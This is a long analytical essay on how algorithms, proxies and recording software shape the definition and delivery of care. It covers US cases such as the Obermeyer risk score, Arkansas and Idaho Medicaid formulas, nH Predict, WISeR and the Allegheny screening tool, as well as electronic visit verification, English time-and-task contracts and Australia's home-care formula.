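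A trial of the override would provide the most direct evidence. The government could choose some assessment organisations at random and let their assessors override the result if they gave written reasons, while the software still recorded the formula's result. The trial could start fairly quickly because the software already has an override button. After a year, researchers could compare costs, waiting times and admissions to residential care, and read the assessors' reasons. If most overrides relied on facts that the form had no place for, and the people concerned stayed at home longer, assessors should get the power back. If overrides depended mainly on which assessor a person got, the government would have much better evidence for its ban than the old approval rates provide.

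## When the measured proxy and the need for care come apart

Nobody has publicly compared the results of Australia's home-care formula with what later happened to the people it assessed. In the United States, researchers and lawyers have examined several systems that ration or trigger care and found what each one actually measured. Because these systems could not observe need directly, each relied on a measurable proxy for it.

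| System | What it was supposed to measure | The proxy | Who chose the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital risk score | Need for extra health care | Predicted spending | The company that sold the score |
| Arkansas home care | Hours of help a person needs | A group of people with similar use of resources | Researchers designed the groups, and the state set the hours for each |
| Idaho disability budgets | Cost of adequate support | Spending predicted partly from past spending | A state employee |
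| nH Predict | Time needed in rehabilitation | Length of stay of similar past patients | An insurer's subsidiary |
| WISeR | Whether a procedure is worthwhile | A contractor's finding that it meets Medicare's rules | Federal officials |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Risk of abuse or neglect | The chance that the agency will remove the child | Researchers working for the county |

### Health need measured by cost

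American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and easier appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so software ranks the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used ranking in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital between 2013 and 2015 to check how ill patients with the same score were.

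At the score that triggered automatic referral to the programme, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing its accuracy would not have revealed the problem. But Black patients had less access to treatment, and health systems spent about $1,800 less a year on them than on white patients with the same number of conditions.

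The designers had an understandable reason to use cost. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said cost is "a very efficient way to summarize" someone's health needs and is available in many data sets.

In the best-known result, a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows the size of the gap, not what a redesigned program would produce. To estimate the effect of a redesign, they trained new models on the same data with different targets. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the target was cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined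 health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84% in national data on about 3.7 million patients.

New York regulators wrote to the company that owned the software soon after the study appeared. The case has since become a standard test for new methods. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a way to detect a biased target using only 1,024 patient records. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) shows that if the target is a poor proxy, giving a model more information can make it worse at finding people in need, because the extra information may only help it predict the proxy.

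*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original finding concerns one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's national data partly address this limitation, but they don't show how other companies' products behave. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional check of construct validity would have approved cost as a measure, which is too harsh on such checks. Jacobs and Wallach's version tests whether a measure tracks things it shouldn't, and access to a doctor is an obvious candidate.

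### Home care hours in Arkansas

For years, nurces in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care disabled and older people received through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to decide this instead. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

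The algorithm sorted people into Resource Utilization Groups, developed by interRAI, an international network of health researchers. Assessors asked a long list of questions, about 60 of which affected the result. The algorithm followed the answers through a kind of flowchart to place each person in a group with a fixed number of hours. On any of a handful of questions, a score of 3 instead of 4 could reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month. The research behind the groups set only the proportions between them, such as twice as much care for one as for another. Arkansas chose the number of hours, so the same groups could have supported a much more generous programme.

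The Arkansas Department of Human Services said federal officials approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool. The state also said nurses' decisions were open to favouritism. In University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, people who lost hours say there was little evidence of favouritism.

Seven people sued in state court in January 2017, alleging that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The results included going without food, lying in soiled clothing and a greater risk of falls, according to a case summary by midpage (2017). Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who led the challenge, estimates in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts. State officials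 said that many others had gained hours, but recipients complained that the state never produced the figures.

A separate federal case exposed mistakes in the software. De Liban asked Brant Fries, who had developed the groups, to work out one plaintiff's category from her assessment. The state's lawyer then admitted that the state had been using the wrong calculation. Its software supplier had installed a version that ignored diabetes, and Fries later estimated that this had hurt about 19% of recipients. The supplier had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people wrong results, mostly too few hours.

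AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) distinguishes flaws in a system's framework of assumptions from errors in the code. The omission of diabetes from the Arkansas software is hard to classify as either. Fries denied that it was an error, on the grounds that New York used the same version. Arkansas had published no standard for whether diabetes should count towards need, so there was nothing to check the software against.

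In November 2017, the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order protecting the plaintiffs' hours. In May 2018, a trial judge barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it properly adopted the rule, because the public notice had not explained the nature and significance of the change. The Associated Press (2018) reported that the order left open the use of an emergency rule.

Arkansas could not simply return to letting nurses decide. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that a federal official had told the state that Medicaid "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". A legislative panel then cleared new rules for the algorithm, although the panel's chairman said it was "not the system we want", according to another report in the same newspaper. The state replaced the algorithm after 2018. According to a later instalment of *Medicaid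 Home-Based Care*, the replacement was technically simpler but classified 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care.

### Idaho and the right to an explanation

Idaho built its own system to set budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Ritchie Eppink, who represented people whose budgets fell, told the Senate that a state employee fitted formulas that predicted spending from assessment answers and past spending (*Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*, 2023). The prediction became the person's presumptive maximum budget for the year. One man's budget fell from $52,000 to $34,000, although the state's own assessor had noted that he would lose skills and independence with less support.

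When Eppink asked how the state had calculated the budgets, its lawyers called the method a "trade secret". A court ordered the state to disclose it, and it turned out to be an Excel spreadsheet with formulas in hidden cells. More than two-thirds of the records collected to build the spreadsheet were plainly wrong, incomplete, implausible or mismatched with the agency's systems, and one populous region was under-represented. When officials were questioned about the cuts, each testified that another of them could explain them.

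In March 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled the system unconstitutional in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*. Under the US Constitution, a government that takes away a benefit to which someone is entitled must follow fair procedures. This protection is narrower than the general right to an explanation that the case is often said to establish. A federal appeals court had already upheld an order against Idaho's notices because someone who cannot tell why a budget fell cannot effectively challenge it. Winmill also found the formulas so unreliable that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", a passage quoted in ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*.

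The state had to test its system regularly, write down what would justify a higher budget, let people see the assessment booklet, and make sure that everyone had a suitable person to help with an appeal. Eppink's team spent more than $40,000 on experts and over 2,000 hours on legal work to secure these requirements. The dispute then moved to the replacement system, whose publisher wanted to keep the assessors' manual secret, but the ACLU of Idaho reports that the court refused to allow it. Early figures suggested that the new system might also fall short. For 23% of people in one group, its budgets would not meet their needs at all.

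### Recovery measured by length of stay

Older Americans can get Medicare, their public insurance, directly from the government or through a private Medicare Advantage plan. UnitedHealth, the largest private insurer, owns the company behind nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need in a rehabilitation facility. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that the tool compares the patient with a database of about six million others. Someone who breaks a hip might get an estimate of 17 days because similar patients stayed about that long.

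Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's plan covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in November 2023, which alleges that the company knew that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed.

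Many articles call this a 90% error rate, but the people who appeal are not typical of everyone affected, as with the Australian reviews. Some patients also die before their appeal ends. Ross and Herman, who investigated these algorithms for the news site STAT, quote a hospice executive as saying "the appeal outlasts the beneficiary".

Potter described internal documents that set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days nH Predict predicted, and staff who missed it risked discipline. UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict is a guide and does not decide coverage, but a prediction works almost like a rule if staff can lose their jobs for departing from it.

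In 2025 the court dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. The breach-of-contract claims survived because the insurance documents told members that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. By late September 2026, Potter reports, the plaintiffs had forced the company to turn over internal information. The case had not resolved whether the predicted number of days fairly measured what anyone needed. Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

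### Medicare's own experiment

In January 2026 the government began a pilot called WISeR in traditional Medicare, which had seldom required approval before treatment. In six states, private companies use AI to help review requests for certain procedures, including steroid injections for back pain and some nerve stimulators. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, criticizes the pilot but sets out the reasoning behind it, which is that Medicare pays for each service separately and so gives doctors a reason to order too many.

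The companies' pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim", according to a government audit quoted in Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. The payment formula therefore uses unpaid claims as a proxy for avoided waste, but a claim could equally go unpaid because a patient who needed the injection gave up. As safeguards, a clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. The appeal rule does little where few people appeal. In Medicare Advantage, patients appealed only about 12% of denials in 2023.

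Medicare's pilot of AI prior authorization started poorly. Some doctors and patients called it "horrendous", while federal officials defended prior approval as a way to contain costs and fraud (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of government records, obtained through a lawsuit, that include reports of harm to patients. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait. Within three months of the launch, Medicare had written to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable denials. In July, an attempt to end the pilot failed in the Senate on a party-line vote (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior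 authorization pilot*).

The pilot has also done what its designers intended, at least on one measure. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in October. In the first six months, epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states and the other targeted services by about 20%, with no significant change in services outside the pilot. This is good evidence that WISeR reduces the use of these procedures. It doesn't show whether WISeR reduces the right ones, because a procedure that is wasteful on average still helps some patients. To find that out, researchers would need to follow the people who went without and record their pain and any other treatment they had.

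### Neglect measured by the agency's later actions

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect decide whether to investigate. Since 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the county's records about the family. Rhema Vaithianathan, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and their colleagues designed it. The county has no record of which children are truly being neglected, so the model predicts whether the child welfare agency will remove a child from home within two years. An early version also predicted whether someone would report the family again.

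The political scientist Virginia Eubanks criticised both prediction targets, new reports and removal, in *Automating Inequality* (2018). Neighbours and teachers report some families more readily than others, and removal is the agency's own action, which may or may not follow from what a parent did. The records also contain more about poor families. For example, they include a mother's drug treatment at a public clinic but not treatment she pays for at a private one. The designers later stopped predicting new reports but kept predicting removal.

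*The Devil is in the Details* (2023), by researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, also criticized inputs that recorded whether a person had ever had contact with a public system, such as the county jail, because a parent could never clear that part of the record. A 2022 study led by Hao-Fei Cheng estimated that the tool used alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children. The actual gap, with staff free to disagree with the score, was 9 points. County officials called the comparison hypothetical because the tool has never made decisions alone.

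The designers' best reply is their 2020 comparison of the scores with hospital records, which the agency does not control. Children with the highest scores had far more hospital visits for injuries than children with low scores. If the tool had only learned the agency's habits, there would be no strong reason to expect this. The result is less reassuring about neglect than about physical danger, since a hungry or unsupervised child may never go to hospital. A defender can add that call screeners do not decide on removals, which a court has to review, so the target is at least partly independent of the decision the score informs.

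### Treating what people received as what they needed

Most of these proxies come from records of past services. Suppose one woman needs 10 hours of help a week but has received only 6, because the agency near her is short of staff. Another needs 7 hours and has received all 7. The hours received depend on both need and the share of it that services met, so a model that predicts them perfectly will rank the second woman above the first. Collecting more data on hours received will not correct the order.

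Idaho's budgets and the hospital score fit this pattern closely. A past stay in nH Predict's database may have ended because the patient had recovered or because the insurer had stopped paying, and the number of days doesn't show which. If the database includes stays that earlier predictions cut short, later predictions could become shorter still. The proxy explains less of the damage in Arkansas. The groups there reflect research on the resources people use, but the state's choice of hours probably did much of the damage.

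Past provision can also overstate need. WISeR assumes that doctors have provided more of certain procedures than patients needed, and there is decent evidence for this. In Allegheny, the relationship between past provision and need depends on how closely the agency watches a family. In both cases past provision is a poor measure of need, so officials cannot correct the error by adding the same amount to everyone's score.

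### The defence that every measure is a proxy

A designer could answer that nobody has ever measured need directly. A nurse visiting Mrs Hall also relies on proxies, such as how tidy the kitchen is, how well she explains herself and how the last few clients compared. These proxies are invisible and vary between nurses, and no outsider can rerun them with a different target. Fries thought Arkansas had introduced its system badly and had advised giving staff room to adjust the results. He still defended using a complicated algorithm that most people could not follow, saying that his washing machine isn't simple.

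The hospital study provides some of the best evidence for this defence. Doctors could enrol patients whom the score had not automatically selected, but they corrected only a small part of its bias, and changing the score's target corrected much more. In Allegheny, an analysis of decisions made before staff had the tool found that they had screened out about a quarter of the families it would have scored highest and investigated nearly half of those it would have scored lowest. But this comparison is partly circular because it judges the staff by the tool's own scores.

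A randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado avoids this problem. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills found that children had fewer hospital visits for injuries when child-protection workers could see the scores. The workers seem to have spent less effort on what the score already covered and more on the details of the call, and they did not simply follow the scores. This suggests that a flawed proxy can still be useful to someone who is free to disagree with it.

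The defence is a good answer to anyone who would reject a measure merely because it is a proxy, but it does not excuse a proxy that its owners have never checked. The hospital score's designers could have compared it with patients' illnesses before selling it, and Idaho could have noticed that most of its records were unusable. Arkansas and Idaho also made such mistakes much harder to find by keeping the details from the people affected.

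### What courts have required

Courts in these cases have mostly ruled on procedure. Arkansas had to give proper public notice before changing how it measured need. Idaho had to give reasons people could use in an appeal, disclose its assessment materials and provide a workable review. In West Virginia, a federal judge let the state introduce a new budgeting system in 2018 because its standards were transparent and people could challenge errors, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Michael T. v. Bowling*. He did not have to decide whether those standards described need correctly.

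The Idaho judgment comes closest to a ruling on the definition of care. Winmill found that the formulas would never produce an adequate budget for about 15% of people, so his findings covered results as well as explanations. But he held the state to its own aim of paying for adequate support, and did not say what adequate support includes or choose a different target. None of the courts in these cases did, and judges would probably be reluctant to, since the choice involves public money and disputed values.

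In 2024 guidance, Medicare told private plans that they may use a predicted length of stay to help make a decision, but may not end someone's care based on that prediction alone. They must also consider the individual patient's condition. The guidance rejects predicted length of stay as a sufficient definition of need, but leaves it to plans to show that they considered more than the prediction. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor whose work appears in The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* (2026), wants regulators to require safety checks before insurers use such software.

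The AI Now Institute warned in 2018 that lawsuits over missing notice would become harder to bring as these systems spread. A state that has learned from Arkansas can announce its formula, publish the weights, explain each result and still give Mrs Hall too few hours. She would know which definition had left her without enough care, but would have to persuade legislators to change it.

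## What happens to care work when software defines it

The formulas and scores described so far mostly affect how much care someone gets. Other software records what care workers do once they arrive, and the record often affects their pay. Supporters hope that recording care work will get it noticed and rewarded, but critics fear that employers and governments will count only the work that the software can record.

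### Nurses write their own list

In the 1990s, nursing researchers in Iowa published the Nursing Interventions Classification, a list of 336 things nurses do. According to *Classifying Nursing Work*, by Bowker, Star and Spasser, nurses wanted such a list because hospital accounts often included the cost of nursing in the price of the room, and some hospitals took nurses' notes out of a patient's file after discharge and later destroyed them. A nurse could spend an hour calming a frightened patient without leaving any record for an accountant or a researcher to find.

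Each entry has a label, a definition, a set of activities and some background reading. Some entries are technical, such as delivering painkillers into the space around the spinal cord, but others cover instilling hope and using humour. The humour entry has 15 activities, such as finding out what kind of jokes the patient enjoys. It is hard to say when humour starts and stops, because a nurse usually jokes while doing something else, such as changing a dressing.

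Bowker, Star and another sociologist, Stefan Timmermans, studied the designers at work. They found that the classification had to balance comparability, visibility and control, and that no design could maximise all three. Comparability requires hospitals to use the same terms. Visibility requires the classification to include work that others overlook. Control is how tightly the classification prescribes the work, and so how much nurses can still decide for themselves.

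If the list divided comforting a patient into 20 steps and nurses had to tick each one, the work would be visible and easy to compare, but a manager could also time the steps and give the simpler ones to lower-paid staff. If every ward wrote its own entries, nurses would keep their discretion but nobody could compare the wards. Bowker and colleagues admired the designers' deliberately vague compromise, which made hospitals keep the standard labels and definitions but allowed modest changes to the activities.

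Even the nurses who designed the classification left out some of what nurses do. Research supported leech therapy, but the designers omitted it from the first edition because they feared critics would seize on it. They added it to the second edition, once they thought the classification had proved itself. Some nurses who tested the classification on a new computer system said it was like having to speak a different foreign language every day. The designers suspected that some nurses chose from the options already on the screen when they could have found a better description by searching.

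Bowker and colleagues make a strong case that work missing from hospital information systems is hard to evaluate or reward. They give much less evidence that recording this work brings nurses better pay or more colleagues, and they call the drawbacks of visibility "as yet uncertain". They also point out that anyone who wants to show that a system's list of nursing work leaves something out needs records of the missing work, but the records contain only what is on the list.

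### Checking in and out of care

American home care workers had much less say in what their records would contain. In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which requires states to use electronic visit verification (EVV) for home care funded by Medicaid. The deadlines were January 2020 for personal care and January 2023 for home health care. According to the federal Medicaid web page *Electronic Visit Verification*, the federal government reduces its share of costs by up to 1% for states that miss a deadline.

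Home care workers usually check in and out through a phone app. KFF's *Understanding Medicaid Home Care Amid CMS Focus on Potential Fraud and Abuse* (2026) lists the six things a system must record: the type of service, who received it, who provided it, the date, the place, and the start and end times. If Medicaid paid for Mrs Hall's bath, the log might show "personal care" at her address from 8:00 to 8:45, and the entry would be the same whether the worker chatted with her or ignored her.

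Regulators had good reasons to want better records. Miller, Breslin and Chapman (2021), in *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers*, note that federal investigators opened more than 200 cases of fraud, harm or neglect in personal care between late 2012 and 2016. The work happens in private homes, and some clients have dementia and cannot easily report that a worker never came. MACPAC's *Electronic Visit Verification for Personal Care Services* adds that the records can help find gaps in care. An alert at 8:15 that nobody has arrived would help Mrs Hall far more than a blank timesheet on Friday.

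Employers also see advantages. HCAOA (2026), an association of home care employers, argued in April that agencies could check visit records against payroll and claims.

Some evidence suggests that fraud has fallen. KFF reports 298 fraud convictions involving personal care attendants in the 2024 financial year, compared with an average of well over 400 a year between 2015 and 2022, before EVV was fully in place. But these figures have no comparison group, and convictions also depend on how hard investigators look. Effective monitoring might increase convictions at first by making fraud easier to prove.

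The Congressional Budget Office projected savings of $290 million over ten years. The system affects about 4.8 million people, so that is only about $6 per person per year, or 24 minutes of a worker's time at $15 an hour. If checking in and out took even one extra minute a visit, someone with daily visits would lose about six hours of care a year. The projection does not include the benefit of catching missed visits, which could be worth much more to clients than the money.

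### What workers and clients say about EVV

Mateescu's *Electronic Visit Verification*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, draws on interviews with advocates, activists and 20 workers and clients. She found that the verification systems reflected a poor understanding of how home care works, and that tracking a worker also meant tracking the client. Workers and clients took on extra tasks that nobody acknowledged. She also describes an atmosphere of suspicion that discouraged disabled and older people from going about their daily lives.

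Some apps use GPS to draw a boundary around the client's home and flag any check-in outside it. Shestack's *Electronic Visit Verification Surveils Homecare Workers and Clients* retells a case from Mateescu's report. Rafaela is the registered carer for her mother, Ana, and also has two young children. On busy days she brings Ana to her own house. Ana still gets care there, and perhaps some time with her grandchildren, but the app flags the visit as a possible irregularity.

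Mateescu argues in *Working against the Clock* (2024) that EVV draws finer distinctions between paid and unpaid care. For example, Rafaela might cook one meal for both her mother and her children. With a paper timesheet, she and her mother could agree informally how much of the time was paid work. An app that requires exact start and end times makes that harder.

Miller and colleagues interviewed 12 clients and eight workers in Ohio, Illinois and Texas. Some clients who needed the toilet at the start of a visit had to wait while the worker logged in. Workers and clients felt rushed and anxious about checking in and out at exactly the right time, and some workers relied on clients to help correct errors. Shestack reports that in Arkansas, glitches left one worker's pay $900 short, and her client used his emergency savings to cover the gap.

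These studies show how the system can harm people, but the samples are too small to show how often it does. The accounts also overlap, since Mateescu co-wrote a Guardian article on the Arkansas app, according to Marketplace's *An app to track home health care aides has unintended effects*. Some people Miller and colleagues interviewed liked that EVV could hold workers to account, especially for older clients who could not monitor them. When it worked, it also kept more accurate records than paper timesheets.

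### How much of this the law requires

The *21st Century Cures Act* says its EVV section may not be read to "impede the manner in which care is delivered". Under official guidance in slides published by ADvancing States, an association of state agencies, states do not have to track workers or clients continuously. A state must record where a visit took place, but it does not have to treat every visit outside the home as suspect. Much of Rafaela's trouble therefore comes from choices that states and software suppliers made. The guidance is stricter about timesheets. Web-based ones are not enough, even if both worker and client verify them.

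Auditors can also push states to record care more narrowly. HHS OIG's *Kansas’s Implemented Electronic Visit Verification System Could Be Improved* found that the Kansas system did not check whether the tasks workers recorded matched those in each client's approved plan. Kansas agreed to add the check, and in March 2026 the federal auditors closed the recommendation as implemented.

The auditors' request was reasonable, since Medicaid should not pay for services nobody approved. But the check also turns the approved plan into the working definition of care. Suppose Mrs Hall's plan lists only bathing, and her worker finds her crying and sits with her instead. The worker can risk a rejected claim or record a bath that did not happen, in which case the stricter check has made the data less accurate.

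Workers and disabled people have opposed EVV together. In 2018 two unions representing home care workers in California called the requirement to report in real time "inherently burdensome" and warned that harder jobs and less reliable pay would worsen the shortage of workers. Shestack reports that unions have also feared governments will use the data to justify cutting services. Stop EVV, a campaign led by disabled people and care workers, objects to the system as a violation of privacy.

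Some care providers also object to the paperwork. The Michigan HomeCare & Hospice Association's *Medicaid and Electronic Visit Verification*, a May 2026 presentation, lists changing the requirements to reduce administrative burdens as a priority. Their objection is much narrower than the campaigners', because a system could be easy for an agency to run and still flag Ana for visiting her daughter.

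### Care bought by the minute in England

Many English councils have bought home care by "time and task", where a plan lists what the worker should do and how many minutes it should take. Moore and Hayes's *The Electronic Monitoring of Care Work* describes contracts that pay care companies only for the time workers spend with clients. Electronic monitoring makes it practical to count that time to the minute.

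Suppose a worker makes eight half-hour visits with 15 minutes of travel between each. Her round takes five hours and 45 minutes, but the council pays only for the four hours she spends with clients. The company has to cover travel, training and supervision from that payment, which gives it a strong incentive to minimise paid time outside visits.

Hayes and Moore, in *Care in a Time of Austerity*, argue that this reduces care to "a consumption of time". *Work time technology and unpaid labour in paid care work*, a study of 30 women who worked in English home care, contrasts clock time with "nature's time", the pace that bodies and illnesses set. One care worker said that when she stayed an extra hour because somebody had fallen or was unwell, the council would not pay the agency for the hour, so the agency would not pay her. She stayed anyway because she felt she had a duty of care.

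Her unpaid hour also makes the contract look better than it is. If the records show only the paid half-hour, a planner could conclude that half an hour was enough. Using past services to measure need causes the same problem, except that here the worker did provide the unrecorded care, without pay.

The American and English systems both record when a worker arrives and leaves, but in England the recorded minutes can also set the price. Some of the harm therefore comes from the payment rule and would remain even if the software were flawless. *Is it time for job quality?* (Burns, Hamblin and colleagues, 2023) considers ways of organising home care that allow for both kinds of time. A council could, for instance, pay for a worker's whole shift and use the log only to spot missed visits. The council would sometimes pay for idle time, but a worker could stay with someone who had fallen without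 losing money.

### AI that writes the notes

Social workers and care providers have begun to use software that turns recorded conversations into notes. Centre for Care's *AI in care* (2025) describes software that transcribes assessments and then creates care plans. Such a tool treats care mainly as what people say aloud, arranged under a template's headings. If Mrs Hall says she manages her bath well but there are magazines in it, the draft will probably repeat what she says. It will include the magazines only if the social worker mentions them or adds them later.

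The main attraction of care software is less time on paperwork, which can help staff. *The acceptability and effectiveness of eHealth interventions to support assessment and decision-making*, a review of technology in care homes, covers one study that linked digital assessment tools to lower stress and burnout. In another, an electronic record with a computerised care plan led to significantly more nursing interventions and activities. If the researchers counted the interventions from the records, part of the increase could be better recording.

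These were different tools, so they are only indirect evidence about AI note-taking. Centre for Care says that people have assumed the financial benefits of digital technology in care without showing them. It also warns that AI may turn care into a "datafied" list of tasks. Even if the software saves a social worker an hour a day, her manager decides whether she spends it with the people already on her caseload or takes on new cases.

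Care workers have asked for more say over these tools. Gerlich, who runs the Care Workers' Charity, objects in *Whose Data Is It Anyway?* that AI can reduce skilled workers to "data collectors". The charity helped produce the workers' statement of expectations, which is not a union agreement and does not bind employers.

### Staffing scores and shift matching

Some hospitals use software that scores patients' needs to estimate how many nurses a ward requires. If the score leaves out some of the work, the ward can have too few nurses. Suppose a ward has 20 patients, and each needs ten minutes of reassurance per shift that the software does not count. That adds up to 200 minutes, or about 40% of one nurse's eight-hour shift. The nurses can skip the reassurance, rush something else or stay late. Adding emotional support to the software's categories would help only if the staffing formula also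 allotted time for it.

*Clinical and Operational Outcomes Associated with the Adoption of a Digital Wound Care Solution* compares nurses' home visits before and after a company introduced software for managing wounds. The average visit became 0.8 minutes shorter, which the study treats as greater efficiency. Nurses may previously have spent that time measuring wounds, which few patients would miss, or talking with patients.

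Over the same period, the share of visits by licensed practical nurses, who have less training than registered nurses, rose from 11.3% to 13.2%. Bowker and colleagues had warned that describing nursing as separate tasks could let managers reassign the supposedly unskilled parts. The shift was small, and the total number of visits also fell by a fifth, so something other than the software may have caused it. The shift may also be fine for patients if the less-trained nurses can do the work well.

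Other software assigns home care workers to clients. *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which home health aides worried that matching algorithms ignored personality, compassion and empathy. The aides also feared losing the little contact they had with their agencies. A program that matched workers only by availability and distance could send Mrs Hall a different worker every day and still count each shift as filled.

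Kawakami and colleagues think workers' power affects how good these tools become. When hospitals introduced software to advise doctors, many ignored it, which gave developers a reason to find out what doctors wanted. Aides usually cannot refuse to use a tool, so developers have less reason to ask. Staff who screened calls about child neglect in Allegheny County also felt they could disagree with the score only a limited number of times, so they rationed their disagreements. If this explanation is right, a union contract that let workers refuse a tool might do more to improve it than consulting them again.

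Workers might also use the records to advocate for themselves. *Exploring Data-Driven Advocacy in Home Healthcare Work* (2025) identifies potential in this because home care now produces so much data. For the English worker who stayed after a fall, a log that kept running would be good evidence for a pay claim. But she would need access to it, and the software would have to record time that nobody had agreed to pay for.

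### Testing whether recording helps

A fair test would measure care independently of the log. Researchers could phone a random sample of clients to ask whether anyone came and what they did, observe some visits with permission, and ask workers to keep diaries of unpaid time. They would also need to record how often clients went out, how many workers quit, and how many paychecks were wrong. To measure fraud, they could audit the same number of visits under each system, so that a system that detects more fraud is not mistaken for one in which more fraud occurs.

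American states could randomly assign home care agencies to a strict or a lenient version of electronic visit verification (EVV). Both would record the six required items and send an alert when nobody arrived, but only the strict version would flag visits away from home and reject tasks outside the care plan. If the lenient version prevented as much fraud and as many missed visits, and clients went out more, there would be little reason to keep the extra restrictions. If fraud was much higher under the lenient version, the restrictions would be easier to defend.

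English councils could test the payment rule separately from the monitoring by monitoring all care companies the same way but paying some by the minute and others by the shift. If workers at the companies paid by the shift stayed longer when clients fell or were ill, and missed no more visits than workers at the other companies, the councils could keep the log and stop using it to set the price.

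## Whether participation changes what gets built in

Care workers have asked for more say over the software they use. Supporters of co-production expect this to change how the software defines care, but an organisation can invite people to meetings and still build what it had already planned. To judge whether participation made a difference, it helps to know what the participants could decide, who could overrule them, and what changed afterwards.

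### Designing the form but not the formula

Lynda Henderson sat on the working group that developed the questionnaire behind Australia's home-care formula. She represented the Older Persons Advocacy Network (OPAN), a national body that speaks for older people who use aged care. HelloCare's *She helped design the aged care reforms* (2026) reports that the group intended assessors to finish in about 45 minutes, add notes in text fields, and go back to earlier sections to make their answers more accurate, so that their judgement could refine the result.

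The text fields survived, and The Medical Republic reports that an official told senators that assessors in the trials had valued them. But the formula does not use the notes, and assessors can no longer change the funding level it produces. The same official said that a classification algorithm had always been part of the plan. The working group therefore influenced what assessors ask and write down, but the government decided that the formula's result would be binding.

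"The government cheated, and tricked us," Henderson told HelloCare. She now receives home care herself and has had to cut back because some prices have gone up. Her account is one member's recollection, and the group's own papers would be better evidence of what it agreed. But officials have confirmed an important part of her account, that assessors could override the tool during the trials.

People disagree about Henderson's role. In the comments under HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026), one reader wrote that she had joined as someone with experience of caring for a partner. A reply in Henderson's name said that she was there for OPAN, not as a "caregiver", and had a solid background in psychometrics (the science of psychological measurement). If nobody writes down what each member is there to contribute, officials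 can later cite the same person as proof that they got technical review and that they listened to carers.

Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials told a Senate Estimates hearing, where senators question departments about their spending, that they had held no consultation on the final algorithm. An outside firm had reviewed the trial data, but no care provider, advocacy group or independent expert had audited the results. The department's secretary, Blair Comley, said there was "a very significant line of sight" between the earlier validation work and the finished algorithm, but found it hard to say whether the two were, for example, 97% the same.

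Comley's defence is reasonable for small adjustments, since no department can reconvene a working group every time it changes a weight. But the percentage of the formula that stays the same is a poor guide to how much a change matters. A formula could keep 97% of its weights and lose the one for wandering. Removing the override affects everyone whose needs the formula gets wrong, even though the formula itself stays the same.

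At the hearing, Senator David Pocock described a man with severe sight loss who could find his own toilet because he knew the house well. The algorithm classed him as mobile and continent and put him on level two, although he couldn't see whether things were dirty or which medicines he was taking. Pocock thought any experienced clinician would have chosen level four. If the department had asked a few people with sight loss to try the final version, they might well have spotted the problem.

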